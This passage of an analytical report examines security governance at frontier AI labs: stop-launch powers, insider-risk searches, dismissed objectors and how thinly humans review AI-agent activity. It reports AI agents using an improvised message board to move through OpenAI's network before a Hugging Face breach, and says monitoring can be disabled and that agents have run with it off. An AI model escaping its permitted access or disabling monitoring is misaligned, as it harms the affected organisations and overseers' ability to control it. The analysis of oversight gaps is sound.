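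Brockman has other responsibilities that may conflict with security. In July 2026 he took over the ChatGPT business, which made him OpenAI's "new second-in-command", according to a CNBC report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Two people told Reuters, in a story NDTV republished, that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, now also leads a project to secure the company's internal systems. One said Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work in August. A product executive may be the best person to get such work done, because he can order engineers to do it. But if these reports are right, a security engineer who wants to delay a product may have to persuade the people responsible for shipping it.

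In the company cases, security staff who were close to the chief executive did more of what he wanted. Altman's reported distance from security is therefore mildly reassuring. But Brockman resigned within hours when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, so either man might well support an improper order from the other.

Anthropic's published policy covers who approves models more than who directs the security department. The 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, let the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a model's safeguards were good enough. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share that decision with the board. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

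Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to much larger companies, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so it is less clear from outside which executive their security staff obey from day to day. A parent company could protect security staff from the head of the lab. For example, the head of Google DeepMind presumably can't replace Google's security department. The parent company offers no such protection at xAI, because Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, or at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes.

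### Who can stop a launch or a training run

OpenAI's documents and statements divide the power to stop things among several groups.

| Decision | Who makes it | Part played by security staff |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Leadership, advised by an internal group; a board committee can delay the release | They have regular contact with the committee |
| Pausing a run or test after a serious alert | Safety, security and research teams | They are one of the three teams |
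| Giving access to unreleased weights | Several approvers together | They probably administer the approvals |
| Pausing training for weeks | OpenAI hadn't said by mid-August 2026 | Unclear |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership approve or reject recommendations on releases from a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from across the company. The board committee oversees these decisions. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release, in an interview republished by Fortune (2025). He later testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure.

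The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The group also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that led up to the Hugging Face attack. The committee can't stop something it hasn't heard about, so private meetings with security staff could be as useful to it as its formal powers.

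The clearest power OpenAI has given its security staff dates from August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch its more capable models during training and tests. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

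Staff therefore no longer have to prove something is wrong before they stop an expensive run. But the rule covers misbehavior by models, not by executives. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether leadership can overrule a pause or who decides when the run resumes.

OpenAI staff had a chance to stop the test before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that were using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises OpenAI's technical report, says the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Another team had noticed the message board a month earlier. Not For Private Gain says that the agents crashed a server on 4 July, and that OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests three days later.

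Axios doesn't mention any executive overruling the on-call staff. The staff seem to have been more like the nurses in the obedience experiments who had never heard of the drug, in that they could have refused but didn't understand what they were looking at. Time pressure may also have affected them, since executives had told employees who asked for better monitoring that the tests had to go ahead quickly.

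Staff may act slowly even when they recognise a problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes another incident that OpenAI disclosed. The monitors flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. A strict 30-minute limit would have ended it about two hours sooner.

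OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. The announcement says only that "we" paused it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said who made the decision. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented the pause to reporters, and Altman said it "is a good time to slow down", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Whoever proposed the pause, the company's leaders supported it in public, so it isn't evidence that staff could impose one on leaders who objected.

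In a more encouraging case, Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI said in September it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. But the Hugging Face attack had already made another security failure much more damaging for the company, and the objections came from researchers, not security staff.

Anthropic also paused some of its work in 2026. Going by its 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have made that decision, but the policy was no longer in force and doesn't show who actually made it.

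OpenAI's leaders have also reorganised the people who judge how dangerous a model is. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web and said that the people responsible for each kind of risk report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain reports to a vice-president in charge of both research and safety, according to a memo that PYMNTS describes. This could get safety staff heard earlier in a model's development, but it also gives them the same boss as the researchers whose work they might want to stop.

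OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased model weights. An engineer who refused to help an executive bypass those approvals could therefore argue that the order would break state law. It would be harder to refuse to keep training a dangerous model, because the engineer could cite only company policy. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI committed in its Preparedness Framework to stop development at a critical level of danger, but did not repeat that commitment in the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*.

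### Whom security watches

OpenAI has good reason to watch its own staff. On 30 September 2026, employees found a recorder that an engineer had allegedly hidden in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had recorded the engineer near it almost a dozen times that month. Prosecutors say he went into the room on 5 October and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises these allegations and reports that his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

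The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Reuters reports that, according to the court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

In 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

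OpenAI's job listings show what its insider risk staff are supposed to do. In 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider risk lead to investigate suspicious activity, as part of a commitment it had made to the White House. More recently, in *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, it sought someone to detect "access abuse and intellectual property theft" and give evidence to the legal and human resources departments. In *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, it sought someone to investigate suspected leaks about secret products, using evidence including door records, device logs and data on who communicated with whom.

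None of the three listings mentions the board, or explains what to do if the suspect is an executive or the leaker is a whistleblower. OpenAI may well have rules for these cases, since job listings leave a lot out. But the 2024 lead and the detection engineer would work with legal and human resources staff, who normally answer to the chief executive. The stealth investigator would help write the procedures for escalating cases, and could include a route to the board if leadership allowed it.

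The detection engineer's job is at-will and pays $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus shares. An engineer who lost it and took three months to find a similar one would lose about $67,000 to $96,000 in base pay. That loss would be painful but manageable, and an engineer who was fired for refusing could easily lose more in shares.

OpenAI's security staff also reportedly use AI to trace leaks. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, they give the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It then suggests which files or channels the information came from and who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* bases this account on a report in The Information with a single unnamed source. It isn't clear whether the method has caught anybody.

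Some invented numbers show how powerful such a search could be. Suppose that 5,000 people work at a company and 2% of them, or 100 people, have opened any given document. If an article draws on one document, there are 100 suspects. If it draws on two, and people choose what to read independently, about 2 people will have opened both by chance. With three documents, the expected number is

$$5{,}000 \times 0.02^3 = 0.04$$

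so anybody who has opened all three is very probably the source. Real colleagues read many of the same documents, which makes the search less precise and could incriminate an innocent member of the same team. Secrecy rules can shorten the list before the search even begins. OpenAI limits some projects to approved people, and one insider said that "you either had everything or nothing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

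The search works equally well on an employee who exposed a danger and one who sold a secret. Only the people who read the results can tell the two apart. At Barclays, security staff resumed a search for an anonymous critic on the chief executive's word. OpenAI also used its models to work out who had planted the recorder. There is no good way to give security staff tools that find spies but not critics, so a lab needs rules about who may order a search and who sees the names.

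In 2025, OpenAI confirmed to The Information that it had recently dismissed some members of its insider risk team, and said it needed changes to deal with a wider set of threats as it grew. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* gives no sign that the dismissed staff had refused an order, and OpenAI's explanation may be complete. Still, the dismissals show that leadership can replace the people who watch for insider threats without explaining much to outsiders.

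Labs have a legitimate reason to publish little about their security work, because the details would help a thief. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs send these details to regulators in a confidential annex covering security violations, vetting, and how many people have each level of access. A regulator who received the annex every few months could notice, for instance, that the number of people with access to a model had fallen from 50 to 5. If the aim is to protect critics as well as secrets, the regulator would also need to ask how many investigations began at an executive's request.

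### What happened to employees who objected

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", three people told Reuters. He argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some directors after an outsider broke into OpenAI's messaging system and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

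Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was dismissed. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that human resources had given him a warning for sending the memo to the board. He said OpenAI later dismissed him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers, although he had removed anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that it fired him instead of just warning him again because of the memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation", and disputed his description of its security.

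Both sides have an interest in their version, and outsiders can't check either. If his is right, going to the board hurt him even though he took nothing outside the company. Even if OpenAI's is right, employees may have concluded that going to the board was risky, because they could see that he had complained and then lost his job.

Nobody obviously lost a job over the warnings of 2026, but the warnings didn't change much either. Before the attack, executives rebuffed the two employees' emails about monitoring. Other workers asked about vulnerabilities in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and sources told Frenkel and colleagues that the company brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes security reports seriously, has internal channels for them, and recognises "a need to move faster".

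The five people who spoke to Reuters described more basic complaints that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many unrelated projects. Three people also said the company hadn't regularly checked the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where it tests models. OpenAI says it now does, and that it keeps model weights and much of its most sensitive work separately.

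Aschenbrenner was not on the security staff, and neither was Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026 and later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The reports don't include the jobs of the two employees who sent the emails. These people warned their superiors, which is the mildest form of refusal and leaves the decision to leadership. None of them is known to have blocked anything.

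In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed that they could break into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. This fits the worry from the Uber case that a security department can be defensive about its own failures. Employees may therefore need somewhere outside the department to take security complaints.

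Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, and that Meta punished and then dismissed him after he raised this with senior executives, including Zuckerberg. Meta said it dismissed him for poor performance. Baig's claims are one side of a lawsuit and concern WhatsApp, not Meta's AI lab, but they involve the kind of access that security staff at a lab control.

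### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023 and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, his interim replacement. On Sunday he returned to the office to negotiate and posted a photo of himself with a visitor's badge, saying it was the first and last he would wear. Late that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November.

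The badge suggests that whoever controlled entry to the building treated Altman as a former employee, as the board had decided, but let him in as a guest. It doesn't show who controlled his accounts or the model weights that weekend, or whose instructions those people followed. Altman also made the security staff's position easier by negotiating, unlike Allen Wu, who stayed in Arm China's offices and disputed the vote. Security staff could respect the board's decision without keeping out a man whom almost all their colleagues wanted back.

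The board lost because staff threatened to stop working, and control of doors or servers doesn't seem to have mattered. That fits the earlier argument about equity. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the company would have been worth far less without its staff. Many probably also trusted Altman, or were angry that the directors had explained so little. Security staff had the same shares and colleagues, so in a longer dispute they might well have sided with Altman, even though the law favored the board.

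There is no widely known case of security staff at a frontier lab refusing an order from their chief executive. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since successful refusals rarely become public. The closest case is from 2022, when Twitter engineers kept outside writers off their systems. Twitter, later renamed X, became part of xAI in 2025, but at the time it was a social media company, and a regulator's order supported the engineers.

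### How little AI activity humans still review

Security staff can refuse to help with something improper only if they know about it, and AI agents now do much of the labs' work. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, estimate that humans review less than 0.01% of what such agents do.

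For Anthropic, they work backwards from two figures that the company published. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and these make up one or two in every thousand. The weekly total must therefore be between 50 million and 100 million. Humans read about 50 of them, so the share is at most

$$\frac{50}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001\%$$

At OpenAI, the monitors pass on between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' internal coding sessions for review.

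These figures are rough, because the two companies measure slightly different things and Anthropic's numbers cover only its most-used internal platform. A low percentage isn't alarming in itself, since most of this activity is routine and the monitors are supposed to pick out the worst of it. It would be more useful to know how much the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They have run such tests on monitors at both companies, but say nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

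Even the flagged cases mostly go unread by people. At Anthropic, humans see about one in 2,000 of them. Suppose that an improper project produced 20 flagged transcripts and that the choice of what to read were random. The chance that a human saw at least one would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2{,}000}\right)^{20} \approx 1\%$$

In practice, other AI models filter and summarise the flags before reviewers see them, so a blatant case should have a much better chance of being reviewed than if flags were picked at random. But this gives a lot of power to whoever sets the filter. A serious incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 flags, which would take about 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week, although a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

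The monitors may also miss misconduct ordered by an executive. OpenAI's monitors check for agents that gain unauthorized access, steal data, cause damage or try to defeat safeguards. An agent that did something improper on an authorized executive's instructions might not do any of these things. A human engineer with the same instructions might at least wonder about them and mention them to a colleague. Someone with privileged access might also be able to turn the monitoring off. Anthropic acknowledges that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring", and OpenAI's agents have started deployments with monitoring disabled.

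OpenAI expects AI models "to soon drive most security work". Agents would then investigate other agents, and fewer employees would see an order early enough to object. People still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues list Responsible Scaling Officers, chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees as examples of these decision-makers, but they don't list heads of security.
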